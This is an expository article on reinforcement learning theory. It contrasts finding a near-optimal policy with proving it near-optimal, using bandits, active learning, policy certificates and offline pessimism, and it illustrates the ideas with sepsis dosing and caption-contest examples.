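# Verifiable and unverifiable learning in reinforcement learning: what online interaction and offline data can guarantee

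## Background: learning by interaction, learning from records, and proof of success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program, called the learner, looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole sequence. Some learners act, observe what follows and adjust, while others get only a fixed set of records from someone else's decisions. Either kind may find a near-optimal policy without being able to prove that it is near-optimal. Proof usually requires more data, sometimes far more, and may be impossible with a fixed set of records.

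Doctors treat sepsis, a potentially fatal complication of infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that learned a dosing policy from hospital records. Wighton's account from Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the records covered 96,000 patients and that mortality was lowest where the doctor's doses matched the program's.

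The policy may well be better than the doctors, but the records don't show what a different dose would have done for each patient. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered critics by stressing that they had evaluated the policy only retrospectively. They conceded that one can infer little where the policy and the doctors differ, and they wanted prospective testing before any clinical use.

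Long treatments make this worse. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used records of 19,275 sepsis patients. With 25 possible dose combinations every four hours and up to 20 decisions per patient, there were roughly 10²⁸ possible courses of treatment. Judging a new policy from raw outcomes requires patients whose doctors made every choice the policy would have made, and only a tiny fraction of the histories qualify. The learned policies in the study also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the option that almost nobody had tried looked better.

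*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures this problem in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit that other researchers had built from hospital records. The simulation has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but the records held enough cases to estimate what happens next for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, so the builders had to invent the outcomes for the rest. If a rarely given treatment works like the average of the common ones, a policy that picks treatments at random keeps 78.0 percent of patients alive, about the same as the doctors' 78.2 percent. If a rarely given treatment kills the patient, the random policy keeps 0.8 percent alive. Both assumptions agree with every estimate that the benchmark takes from the records.

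### Bandits, Markov decision processes and the two tolerances

The simplest model of learning from reward is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each decision is a single choice among A options, called arms, rather than a sequence of choices. Each pull of arm i gives a random reward whose mean μᵢ the learner does not know. For example, a doctor who chooses one drug for each patient faces a bandit if the patients are otherwise interchangeable. A policy here is a choice of arm, and its value is that arm's mean reward.

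An episodic Markov decision process adds situations and time. Each episode lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. At step h the learner sees a state sₕ, picks an action aₕ, and receives a reward rₕ, which the theory usually scales to lie between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a next state according to probabilities Pₕ(· | sₕ, aₕ). After step H the episode ends and a new one begins. A policy π maps each state and step to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its value is the expected total reward

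V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], with π choosing the actions,

and V⋆ stands for the highest value that any policy reaches. A bandit is the special case with one state and H = 1. In the sepsis problem a state summarises the patient's condition, an action is a pair of doses, and a step lasts four hours. If the only reward is 1 for a patient who survives, the value of a policy is the probability of survival under it.

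A process is Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Whether that holds depends on what the state contains. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. When they repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only about 26 percent of treatment choices.

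Two tolerances, ε and δ, define success. A policy is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V⋆ − ε. Because ε is measured in units of reward, ε = 0.02 in the survival version means at most two more deaths per hundred patients than under the best possible policy. The second tolerance, δ, is the failure rate that the user accepts for the learning procedure. If many people ran the same learner on fresh data, at most a fraction δ of them would get a policy that is not ε-optimal. This is different from the probability that a particular learned policy is bad. Guarantees of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys them.

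In online learning, the learner picks the policy for each episode and sees the result, so it can explore where it knows little. In offline learning, it receives logged data, a fixed set of records of the form (state, action, reward, next state) produced by a behaviour policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the offline approach where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. The drawback is in coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Steier describes an online learner as creating its own coverage and an offline learner as inheriting it.

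### Verifiable and unverifiable learning

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2023) formally defines the two kinds of success for Markov decision processes. It adapts a distinction that Katz-Samuels and Jamieson drew for bandits in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019).

Their Definition 5.1 covers verifiable learning. Fix a class 𝓜 of environments. A learner is (ε, δ)-PAC verifiable over 𝓜 if, whichever M in 𝓜 it faces, it stops after some number of episodes τ_ver and returns a policy π̂ such that

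Pr_M[ V(π̂) ≥ V⋆ − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The number of episodes may vary from run to run, and its average E_M[τ_ver] is the verifiable sample complexity on M.

Definition 5.2 covers unverifiable learning. Here the learner need never stop. After each round k it puts forward its current policy π̂ₖ, and τ_uver is the smallest stopping time for which

Pr_M[ V(π̂ₖ) ≥ V⋆ − ε for all k ≥ τ_uver ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The policy must become ε-optimal and remain ε-optimal, so a lucky guess that the learner later abandons does not count. The average E_M[τ_uver] is the unverifiable sample complexity on M.

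The two formulas look alike but differ in what the time may depend on. A verifiable learner has one stopping rule, which uses only the data and must work in every environment in 𝓜. If two environments can easily produce the same data, and the policy the learner would return is ε-optimal in one but poor in the other, it must not stop yet. The time τ_uver may depend on M itself, so only someone who already knew the true environment could work out when it had arrived. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson write that in their version the time is "for analysis purposes only" and that the algorithm does not have access to it. The learner may have been returning ε-optimal policies since the third episode without any signal that it was doing so.

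Taken literally, the second definition gives a learner that always answers "arm 3" a very low unverifiable sample complexity on every bandit in which arm 3 is best. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano note that both definitions assume the algorithm learns. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson rule out this problem in their lower bounds by averaging over all orderings of the arms, so that a fixed guess gains nothing. They also point out that verifiable success implies unverifiable success, because a learner that has stopped can keep repeating its answer. The converse does not hold, and the gap between the two sample complexities can be very large.

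A learner that has only logged data cannot run another episode when it is unsure, so the natural version of verifiability lets it abstain. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) define verifiability this way for one-step treatment decisions. On every instance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must either abstain or give a correct answer. They use this definition because an algorithm can find the right answer by chance from very few samples, without any sign that it has done so. An algorithm that always abstains also meets this definition, so they separately count how often the algorithm gives an answer.

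Whether success can be proved does not depend only on whether learning is online or offline, although the literature has roughly divided the work that way. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano observe that online theory typically aims at the verifiable goal, while recent offline theory has mostly aimed at the unverifiable one, usually without this being stated. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Policy Certificates* that several standard online guarantees limit only a total, such as the number of bad episodes or the cumulative reward lost while learning. Such a guarantee can hold even when the user does not know whether the next episode will be bad. A fixed data set that happens to be rich enough, on the other hand, can support a proof without any interaction.

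A guarantee also holds only within the class 𝓜. For medical records, the class normally includes an assumption that the state contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes this assumption as rarely true, and Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistic computed from the data can confirm it. A proof from hospital records therefore depends on this assumption, and anyone who states the result should also state the assumption.

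Work on training language models and software agents often uses "verifiable rewards" to mean rewards that a program computes by checking an answer or an action. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), for example, an action on a screen earns reward if it matches a recorded demonstration. This differs from verifiable learning because such a check can establish that one action was right, but not how far the whole policy falls short of the best one.

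### A bandit in which every answer is right

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano illustrate the distinction with a bandit in which every arm's mean is within ε of the best, so any arm is a correct answer. An unverifiable learner can name an arm at random before taking any samples and be right from the first round, which gives E[τ_uver] = 1. A verifiable learner on the same bandit must take many samples to confirm that the arm it names is within ε of the best.

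To see why, take ten arms that all have mean 0.5, with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. Suppose the learner stops without having tried arm 7 and returns arm 1. In a second bandit, identical except that arm 7 has mean 0.9, the learner would have seen the same data, because none of it came from arm 7. It would have stopped at the same point and returned arm 1, which is now 0.4 below the best. (If it had returned arm 7 untried, it would have failed in a third bandit where arm 7 has mean 0.1.) Since the learner must be right in all of these bandits, it has to sample every arm, even in the first bandit, where all arms are equally good and sampling can't improve the answer.

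One pull per arm will not do either, since a single reward says little about a mean. The standard tool for counting how many pulls suffice is Hoeffding's bound. If μ̂ is the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, then for every t > 0

Pr( |μ̂ − μ| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within

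t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the average. With δ = 0.05, a hundred pulls give a margin of about 0.136, and four hundred pulls halve it to 0.068. Each halving costs four times the data, and this is where the 1/ε² in so many sample complexities comes from.

### The certificate

A certificate is a number, computed from the data alone, that bounds how far the returned policy can be from the best one. The basic recipe takes an upper confidence bound U on V⋆ and a lower confidence bound L on V(π̂). If both bounds hold, then

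V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ U − L,

and a learner that waits until U − L is at most ε can stop and make its claim. Steier recommends the same rule for deployment: put the policy to use only when its certificate falls below the tolerance.

In the bandit both bounds come from Hoeffding. The learner looks at all the averages before it chooses which arm to return, and the arm with the highest average is quite likely to be one that had some luck. The margins therefore have to hold for all A arms at once. Dividing the allowed failure rate equally, δ/A for each arm, achieves this and gives every arm the margin b = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2n) ) after n pulls. The upper bound U is the highest average plus b. The learner returns the arm with that highest average, so L is the same average minus b, and the certificate is 2b. It drops to ε once

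n ≥ 2·ln(2A/δ) / ε².

For ten arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,199 pulls of each arm, or 11,990 in all. For a hundred arms it is 165,900. The unverifiable learner in the bandit of near-equal arms needed none of them. (The calculation assumes that the learner fixes n beforehand. One that checks after every pull and stops as soon as the certificate looks small enough has many chances to be fooled, and needs slightly wider margins.)

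Dann and colleagues extended this method to Markov decision processes. Before each episode, their algorithm outputs a policy and a bound on how far that policy is from optimal. Working backwards from the last step, it scores each state and action by adding the average observed reward, the estimated value of where the action leads, and a margin that shrinks as the number of visits grows. The policy chooses the highest-scoring action in every state, and that action's score at the starting state is U. A parallel calculation for the same policy subtracts the margins instead, which gives L. Because a bound of H would always be true but useless, Dann and colleagues also prove a limit on how many episodes can have a certificate above any given ε.

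They tested a version for changing customers or patients on a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions and horizon 5, and changed the mix of cases halfway through 4 million episodes. The policy's true shortfall, which the algorithm never observes, then jumped, and so did the certificate. The correlation between the two was 0.94. One small simulation is weak evidence about practice, but it shows that a worst-case bound can track the real error closely enough to serve as a warning.

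The two halves of a certificate need different data. Records from the states and actions that the returned policy visits are enough for L. U concerns the best policy, so it depends on what every plausible alternative might achieve. Suppose a log contains a million pulls of arm 1, with average reward 0.8, and no pulls of arm 2. The lower bound on arm 1 is then just under 0.8. Arm 2's average reward could still be anything up to 1, so U stays at 1 and the certificate stays slightly above 0.2. Another million pulls of arm 1 would hardly change it. Many offline methods choose the policy with the highest lower bound, a principle called pessimism, but this does not lower U.

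The same thing happens at a larger scale in the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. Alif and colleagues computed the best policy that uses only the well-documented treatments. If the benchmark's estimates are treated as exact, this policy keeps 87.5 percent of patients alive, so L is 0.875 with no statistical margin to subtract. This figure does not depend on any assumption about the rare treatments, because the policy never uses them. But U does depend on them. Their effects can be filled in, consistently with everything the benchmark estimated, so that even random treatment saves 99.7 percent of patients. U must therefore be at least 0.997, and no valid certificate for the 87.5 percent policy can be smaller than about 0.122. Setting U to 1, the ceiling of 100 percent survival, gives a certificate of 0.125. The policy is exactly optimal if the rare treatments carry no hidden benefit, but if they do carry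 one, it could be losing twelve patients in every hundred whom a better policy would save. More records of the common treatments would not settle which is true.

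## What proof costs when the learner chooses its own data

In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, no valid certificate could fall below about 0.122, because the records held too few cases of the rare treatments. A learner that acts in the environment can avoid this limit by trying whatever it knows least about until its certificate is as small as the user wants. But proving how good an answer is can take hundreds of times as much interaction as finding an equally good answer without proof.

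The simplest example comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning without rewards or sequences of decisions. An active learner has a large pool of unlabelled examples and chooses which to have labelled, one at a time. Each label takes effort to obtain (a person may have to read a web page), so the sample complexity here is the number of labels.

### An interval that may not be there

In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman consider points spread evenly between 0 and 1. Points inside an unknown interval are labeled +1, and all others are labeled −1. The interval may be empty, which makes every label −1. The learner must describe the interval. Its error is the share of points its description mislabels, and it succeeds if that error is at most ε.

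Their method has two phases. First the learner asks about random points until one turns out to be positive, which takes 1/w labels on average if the interval has width w. Call that point x. One end of the interval now lies between 0 and x and the other between x and 1, so the learner runs a binary search on each side. It asks about the middle of the stretch that could contain the end, and each answer halves the stretch. Its answer at any time is the smallest interval that contains all the positive points so far, or the empty interval if there are none. The total is about

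1/w + 2·log₂(1/ε)

labels. With w = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first phase takes 10 labels on average and the two searches take about 20, so roughly 30 labels describe the interval to within a thousandth. (Anyone who wants a 95 percent chance of getting through the first phase should allow 29 labels for it, not 10.)

Now suppose the interval is empty. The learner's answer is right before it requests any labels, but proving it takes many. Divide the line into 1,000 slots of width 0.001. If the true interval covered one slot and slightly more, the empty answer would be wrong, and the learner would probably miss the interval without a label from that slot. If the learner checks k slots at random, it misses such an interval with probability about 1 − k/1,000, so for δ = 0.05 it has to check about 950. Halving ε doubles this number but adds only two labels to the binary searches.

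If there can be at most one interval, the answer is hard to prove only when the interval is empty or very narrow. Once the learner has a positive point, the searches locate both ends, and the 30 labels that give the answer also prove it. If there may be two intervals but there is only one, of width 0.1, the same 30 labels still give a correct answer but no longer prove it. A second narrow interval could lie anywhere outside the first, or a narrow gap could split the first, and ruling this out takes labels from nearly all of the 1,000 slots. Balcan and colleagues find the same pattern for decision trees and for linear separators, which divide the examples with a straight boundary.

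A passive learner, which gets the labels of random points, needs on the order of 1/ε labels to locate the ends of an interval. About the same number is enough to prove the answer, and Balcan and colleagues point out that in passive learning the two numbers usually agree up to a constant factor. Letting the learner choose its points creates a gap between finding and proving in this problem, because the learner can then find the interval with a few dozen labels but, in the hard cases, still needs on the order of 1/ε to prove the answer.

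Some researchers had concluded that active learning doesn't help on most problems, based on analyses that counted the labels needed for proof. Balcan and colleagues prove that it nearly always helps when counting only the labels needed to find a good answer. Their theorem covers every class of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible the rules can be. For any passive method on such a class, there is an active method that needs fewer labels, by a factor that grows without limit as ε shrinks. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) calls algorithms "self-verifying" if they determine how many labels they need, and observes that the negative results don't hold without this requirement.

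But nobody can guarantee in advance that 30 labels will be enough, because the length of the first phase depends on w, which the learner doesn't know. For an interval of width 0.002, twice the tolerance, that phase takes 500 labels on average, so finding an accurate classifier takes about as many labels as proving it accurate. Balcan and colleagues note that the distinction between finding and proving disappears if a single number of labels must be enough for every target. A learner that has seen 30 negative labels can't tell whether the interval is empty or merely narrow.

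### Many good arms

A learner can name any arm of a bandit and be right if every arm is within ε of the best, but it has to search through nearly all the arms if only one is good. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson study the cases in between, where m of n arms are within ε of the best and the learner knows neither m nor which arms they are. They call the verifiable goal PAC and the unverifiable goal SimplePAC.

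Finding a good arm should take effort proportional to n/m. If 500 of 10,000 arms are good, 20 arms picked at random have a 64 percent chance of including a good one, and 59 arms have a 95 percent chance. Proving that an arm is good still requires pulling each of the 10,000 arms at least once.

Lower bounds on the number of pulls confirm this. Number the arms from best to worst, and let the rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1. On average, any verifiable learner needs at least on the order of

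log(1/δ) · [ m/ε² + Σ_{i>m} 1/(μ₁ − μᵢ)² ]

pulls. For an unverifiable learner, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson prove a bound of roughly

(1/m) · Σ_{i>m} 1/(μ₁ − μᵢ)²,

leaving out a constant and a correction that is usually small. Each term in the sums is the number of pulls, up to a constant, that it takes to tell one arm from the best. With ε = 0.1, an arm that is 0.5 below the best contributes 4, while each good arm adds 100 to the verifiable bound. The good arms cost the most because it takes many pulls to show that a close rival doesn't beat the chosen arm by more than ε. A bandit with many good arms is therefore cheap to solve and expensive to certify. If the 500 good arms all have the same mean and the other 9,500 lie 0.1 below them, the two bounds are around two thousand pulls for finding and a million for proof, before constants and logarithms.

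Since the learner doesn't know m, it doesn't know how many arms to try. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's algorithm starts with a small random group of arms and keeps adding groups, each twice the size of the last, while it cycles among those it already has. It always recommends the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. Once a good arm's lower bound passes μ₁ − ε, no bad arm can be recommended as long as the confidence bounds hold. The learner can't tell when this has happened because it doesn't know μ₁. Groups somewhat larger than n/m can be quicker, since they are likely to contain an arm whose mean is well above μ₁ − ε.

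Katz-Samuels and Jamieson compared this algorithm with LUCB, a standard method that has a stopping rule, on data from a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest of December 2018. Visitors to a website had rated 9,061 captions as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, about 155 times each. They treated the share of ratings that were at least "somewhat funny" as a caption's true mean, and used these shares to simulate new votes. In runs of 3 million votes, their algorithm settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB for a wide range of ε. LUCB needed several million votes to certify even that its chosen caption was within ε ≈ 0.32 of the best one, which means that up to 32 fewer visitors in every hundred might find it at least somewhat funny.

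LUCB isn't unusually slow here. With 9,061 arms and δ = 0.05, the simple rule from the ten-arm example needs about 2.3 million votes for ε = 0.32 and about 93 million for ε = 0.05. Both are more than the 1.4 million votes the real contest collected.

The measured speed-up is less certain than the theory. The simulation treats estimates from about 155 noisy votes per caption as the truth, and the experiment used a shortcut that drops some groups of arms early. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson acknowledge that the shortcut may discard a good group, so their guarantee on the number of samples no longer holds, although the confidence bounds remain valid.

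### Whether to wait for a proof

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson conclude that designers should optimise algorithms for the unverifiable goal. They argue that the PAC definition conflicts with how people use these algorithms, and that an algorithm built for it can't take advantage of favourable cases, such as a bandit with many good arms. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, noting that the budget in caption contests and some biological experiments is too small for any meaningful guarantee. A method that must try every arm can't guarantee anything when it has fewer samples than arms.

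Zhao and colleagues build on Sequential Halving, which divides a budget into stages and drops the worse half of the remaining arms after each one. They apply it to random groups of arms of increasing size. For bandits with m good arms of similar quality, their method needs about n·ln(1/δ)/(m·ε²) samples, and it doesn't require ε, δ or m as inputs. They also study bandits in which the i-th best arm falls short of the best by (i/n)^α, with α above ½, a curve they fit to the 150 best captions of another contest. In these bandits the method needs about ln(1/δ)/ε² samples regardless of n, because the number of good arms grows in proportion to n, but the number of samples needed to prove that an arm is good would keep growing with n.

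The argument is convincing for a caption contest, where little is lost if the magazine prints the third-funniest caption. It is weaker for sepsis doses, because a poor policy harms patients from the start and the hospital has to decide at some point whether to use it. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson concede that it isn't clear when to stop a SimplePAC algorithm.

Their remedy is to run both kinds of algorithm in parallel. The unverifiable one recommends an arm from the start, while LUCB works towards a certificate for the user's chosen tolerance. When LUCB meets its stopping condition, the procedure ends and returns whichever of the two candidate arms has the higher lower bound. Because the algorithms take turns, each goal takes about twice as many samples as it would alone, but the user gets a good arm early and also a proof if the sampling budget lasts.

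### A million states and one choice that matters

Sequences of decisions offer many more places where a better option could hide. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, analyse BPI-UCRL, an online algorithm that ends with a proof. Like the certificate algorithm of Dann and colleagues, it works backwards from the last step and adds or subtracts a margin to get upper and lower bounds, but here both bounds are on the reward still to come under the best policy. At step h the margin is

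(H − h + 1) · √(β/n),

where n is the number of visits and β is a factor that grows slowly with n and with the confidence required. The margin never exceeds H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps could bring. In each episode the algorithm takes the actions with the highest upper bounds. It stops when the highest upper bound at the starting state is at most ε above the highest lower bound there, and returns the policy that follows the highest lower bounds. With S states and A actions this takes at most on the order of S·A·H⁴·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

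For a given environment, a bound on regret can also guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability after a fixed number of episodes, without a stopping rule. Regret is the total reward that a learner gives up while it learns, which is the sum of V⋆ − V(πₜ) over all episodes. Suppose the expected regret per episode over T episodes is at most ε·δ. Then a policy picked at random from the T policies the learner used is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, since a higher failure rate would push the average above ε·δ. Many algorithms have regret low enough to meet this condition for some T, but Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that a learner with a valid stopping rule sometimes needs more than T episodes.

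The counterexample is an environment shaped like a tree. The learner moves down the branches to a state near the bottom, where it has A actions to choose from, all leading to the same final state. The only reward comes from one of the two actions in that final state, which earns ε on average. Every path through the tree is equally good, so a low-regret learner effectively faces a two-armed bandit. A verifiable learner must also try every action near the bottom often enough to rule out a reward there.

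By their Theorem 4, a suitable algorithm gets its average regret down to ε·δ within

T ≤ (2/(ε²δ)) · [ 36·ln(2SAH) + 16·ln(17/(ε²δ)) + 9ε² ] + 1

episodes, while every verifiable learner needs on average at least

E[τ] ≥ S·A·ln(1/(4δ)) / (16ε²).

With a million states, 100 actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and H = 21, the shortest horizon the theorem allows for a tree of this size, the first formula gives 3.86 million episodes and the second 1.006 billion, about 260 times as many. At least a quarter of the states offer all 100 actions just before the final step, which makes at least 25 million state-action combinations. Each needs about 40 visits, and an episode can visit only one, so the total is about a billion episodes.

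A learner that stopped after 3.86 million episodes would be right to do so in this tree, but it would have tried at most 15 percent of the 25 million combinations. In a tree where one of the untried combinations led to a large reward, it would return a poor policy.

The constants in the theorem are loose, so it doesn't establish a gap for small problems. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and H = 11, it gives at most 2.4 million episodes for low regret and at least about 100,000 for proof. In the example, the final reward equals ε, so every policy in the tree is ε-optimal from the start, and the 3.86 million episodes achieve a much smaller average shortfall of 0.005. If the final reward were 0.2, only policies that make the right last choice would be ε-optimal. The same derivation would then give about 560,000 episodes for low regret, and the billion for proof wouldn't change.

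### What makes proof cheaper

A learner can identify the best policy in fewer episodes if it explores for information and accepts less reward along the way. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) gives an example with a rarely visited state. At the start, the better action leads there with probability p, while the worse action always does. To identify the best policy, the learner must find out which action to take in the rare state. A low-regret learner mostly takes the better first action, so it reaches the rare state in only a fraction p of its episodes. If p = 0.01 and the two best actions in the rare state differ by 0.1, the low-regret learner needs on the order of 10,000 episodes to tell them apart, while a learner that deliberately takes the worse first action needs on the order of 100.

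Wagenmaker and colleagues built an algorithm, MOCA, that explores in this way and stops with a guarantee. Exploring this way reduces the reward earned during learning, which matters little in a simulator but a great deal with patients. It also doesn't help much in the tree. MOCA's bound contains a term that grows with the number of near-optimal choices, and Tirinzoni and colleagues use their example to show that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case.

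Proof also takes less data when arms are compared with a known standard. Showing that an arm beats a fixed threshold requires data only on that arm, not on the others. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson use this to find k arms above a threshold, when m of the n arms exceed it, with a number of samples proportional to k·n/m, while keeping the expected share of false claims low. They simulated a screen of 13,071 fruit-fly genes for those that inhibit a virus, with unmodified cells as the standard. Researchers in the original study had made about 38,000 measurements. Although an estimated 97 percent of the genes had no effect, the new method began to find the others much sooner than an earlier algorithm designed to find all of them. The guarantee applies to the genes the method lists, but does not ensure that they include the strongest inhibitors.

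Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of data needed for the original goal. In *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning*, Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2011) give the learner a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible target before any data arrive. They prove that such a learner can decide for itself when to stop and still always improve on the known results for passive learning. Without a prior, no algorithm that decides for itself when to stop can guarantee this on certain simple problems.

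The interval problem shows how a prior helps. Suppose the two ends are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that the interval is narrower than 0.025 is then just under 5 percent. Any wider interval must contain at least one of 39 evenly spaced points, so the learner labels those points first. If any are positive, it locates the two ends with 12 more labels. If all 39 are negative, it returns the empty interval. It therefore needs at most 51 labels, rather than 950, and its error exceeds 0.001 in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

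This is a weaker guarantee than the one in the definition of verifiable learning, which requires 95 percent success in every environment. The 51-label learner's 95 percent success rate is an average over intervals, and it holds only if the ends of the intervals follow the assumed distribution. If the interval is 0.01 wide, the learner usually misses it.

The policy certificates of Dann and colleagues keep the stronger guarantee. They prove that the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most on the order of

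( S·A·H²/ε² + S²·A·H³/ε ) · ln(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors. When ε is below about 1/(S·H), the first term dominates, and it matches the worst-case minimum for finding an ε-optimal policy at all. In that range a certificate for every episode adds almost nothing to the worst-case cost. At ordinary tolerances the second term is often larger. With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, it is five times the first.

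Computing certificates can even speed up learning. An algorithm that explores with upper bounds has to allow for error in its estimate of future reward, and earlier methods bounded that error indirectly and rather loosely. Dann and colleagues' algorithm also computes a lower bound, so it can use the gap between the two bounds to set narrower margins. This helped reduce the leading term from S·A·H⁴/ε² in previous work to S·A·H²/ε², although the earlier result also covered environments whose behaviour changes from step to step.

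With certificates, the user also doesn't have to fix ε in advance. An ordinary PAC algorithm guarantees nothing until it stops, so a user whose budget runs out first has no proof. A certificate that has reached 0.15 by then still gives the user a proof for ε = 0.15. Steier draws the same contrast between a guarantee for the final policy after N episodes and a bound on the policy currently in use.

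Dann and colleagues' second algorithm computes a separate certificate for each patient when patients differ. A doctor could then follow the policy for common cases and step in for unusual ones, where the certificate is large. The guarantee for this version limits only the sum of the certificates, so large ones may never stop appearing, though they become rarer as learning continues.

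## Learning a good policy from logged data without being able to prove it

An offline learner can't collect more data when its certificate is too large. It can still find a near-optimal policy if the log covers one well, even without knowing which one that is. Whether it can prove that the policy is near-optimal depends on what the log shows about the other policies.

Suppose a bandit has ten arms and rewards between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has mean 0.6 and the other nine have mean 0.45. The log contains 10,000 pulls of arm 1 and none of the others. The user accepts a failure rate of δ = 0.05 and a shortfall of ε = 0.05, so arm 1 is the only acceptable answer. The learner sees the log but doesn't know the means.

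### Choosing the highest lower bound

Returning the arm with the highest average reward goes wrong when some arms have very few records. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the log also contains a single pull of each of the other nine arms. There is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of those nine pulls gives a reward of 1. That arm then has an average of 1, so the method returns it instead of arm 1, which has 10,000 pulls and a true mean reward 0.15 higher.

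A learner that uses the same data to estimate the arms and to pick a winner tends to pick an arm whose estimate is too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show that it can occur even with a nearly ideal log. For any log size of at least 500 records, they construct a bandit in which more than 90 percent of the records come from the best arm, yet the arm with the highest average in the log is worse than the best arm by nearly 0.3 in expectation.

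Pessimism ranks the arms by their lower confidence bounds instead. In the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse, the learner counts the records N(a) of each arm a and computes the average reward r̂(a). It then subtracts the same Hoeffding margin as in the bandit certificate, now as a penalty that differs from arm to arm,

b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

and returns the arm with the highest r̂(a) − b(a). An arm without records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

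With ten arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty for arm 1 is 0.017. If its average reward is 0.6, its score is 0.583, while each untried arm scores −1, so the learner returns arm 1. The nine stray pulls would not change this choice, because the penalty for a single pull is 1.73, and an arm pulled once would score only −0.73 even with a reward of 1.

Three logged pulls of arm 1 would have led to the same choice, whatever rewards they gave. Three pulls bring the penalty just below 1, which is enough to beat the nine arms with no records. The choice is correct because whoever produced the log had pulled a good arm. The other 9,997 pulls strengthen what the learner can guarantee about arm 1.

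### Why only the best arm's records matter

Write a⋆ for the best arm and â for the arm that the learner returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average lies within its penalty of the true mean. In that case

μ(a⋆) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a⋆) − [ r̂(â) − b(â) ] ≤ μ(a⋆) − [ r̂(a⋆) − b(a⋆) ] ≤ 2·b(a⋆).

The first step holds because the returned arm's mean is at least its lower bound. The second holds because the learner chose the arm with the highest lower bound, which is therefore at least the best arm's lower bound. The last holds because the best arm's average is at most b(a⋆) below its mean. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this derivation in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and describe the result as folklore.

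The bound does not depend on the penalties of the other arms. In the ten-arm bandit it is 2 × 0.017, or about 0.035, which is within the tolerance. Adding more untried arms barely changes the bound, because the number of arms appears only inside a logarithm. With a million arms and the same 10,000 pulls of arm 1, the bound is 0.059.

The same derivation works with any arm a in place of a⋆, so the returned arm is at most 2·b(a) worse than a. Therefore, even if the best arm is missing from the log, the learner still does about as well as the best of the well-recorded arms.

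The learner still has no certificate, because the bound 2·b(a⋆) depends on which arm is best, and the learner can't tell that from the log. The theorem holds in either case, but the bound is 0.035 if arm 1 is best and 2 if arm 2 is best. A bound of 2 is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

Theorists express the condition on the log as single-policy coverage, meaning coverage of one good policy, usually the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by the smallest number C⋆ such that

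(share of the best policy's visits that go to s, a) ≤ C⋆ · (share of the log's records at s, a)

for every state s and action a. In a bandit, C⋆ is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the log. It is 1 in the ten-arm example and would be 10 if arm 1 made up a tenth of the records. For a log of N records, their bound on the shortfall is about 2·√(C⋆·ln(2A/δ)/N), so ten times the C⋆ requires ten times the records.

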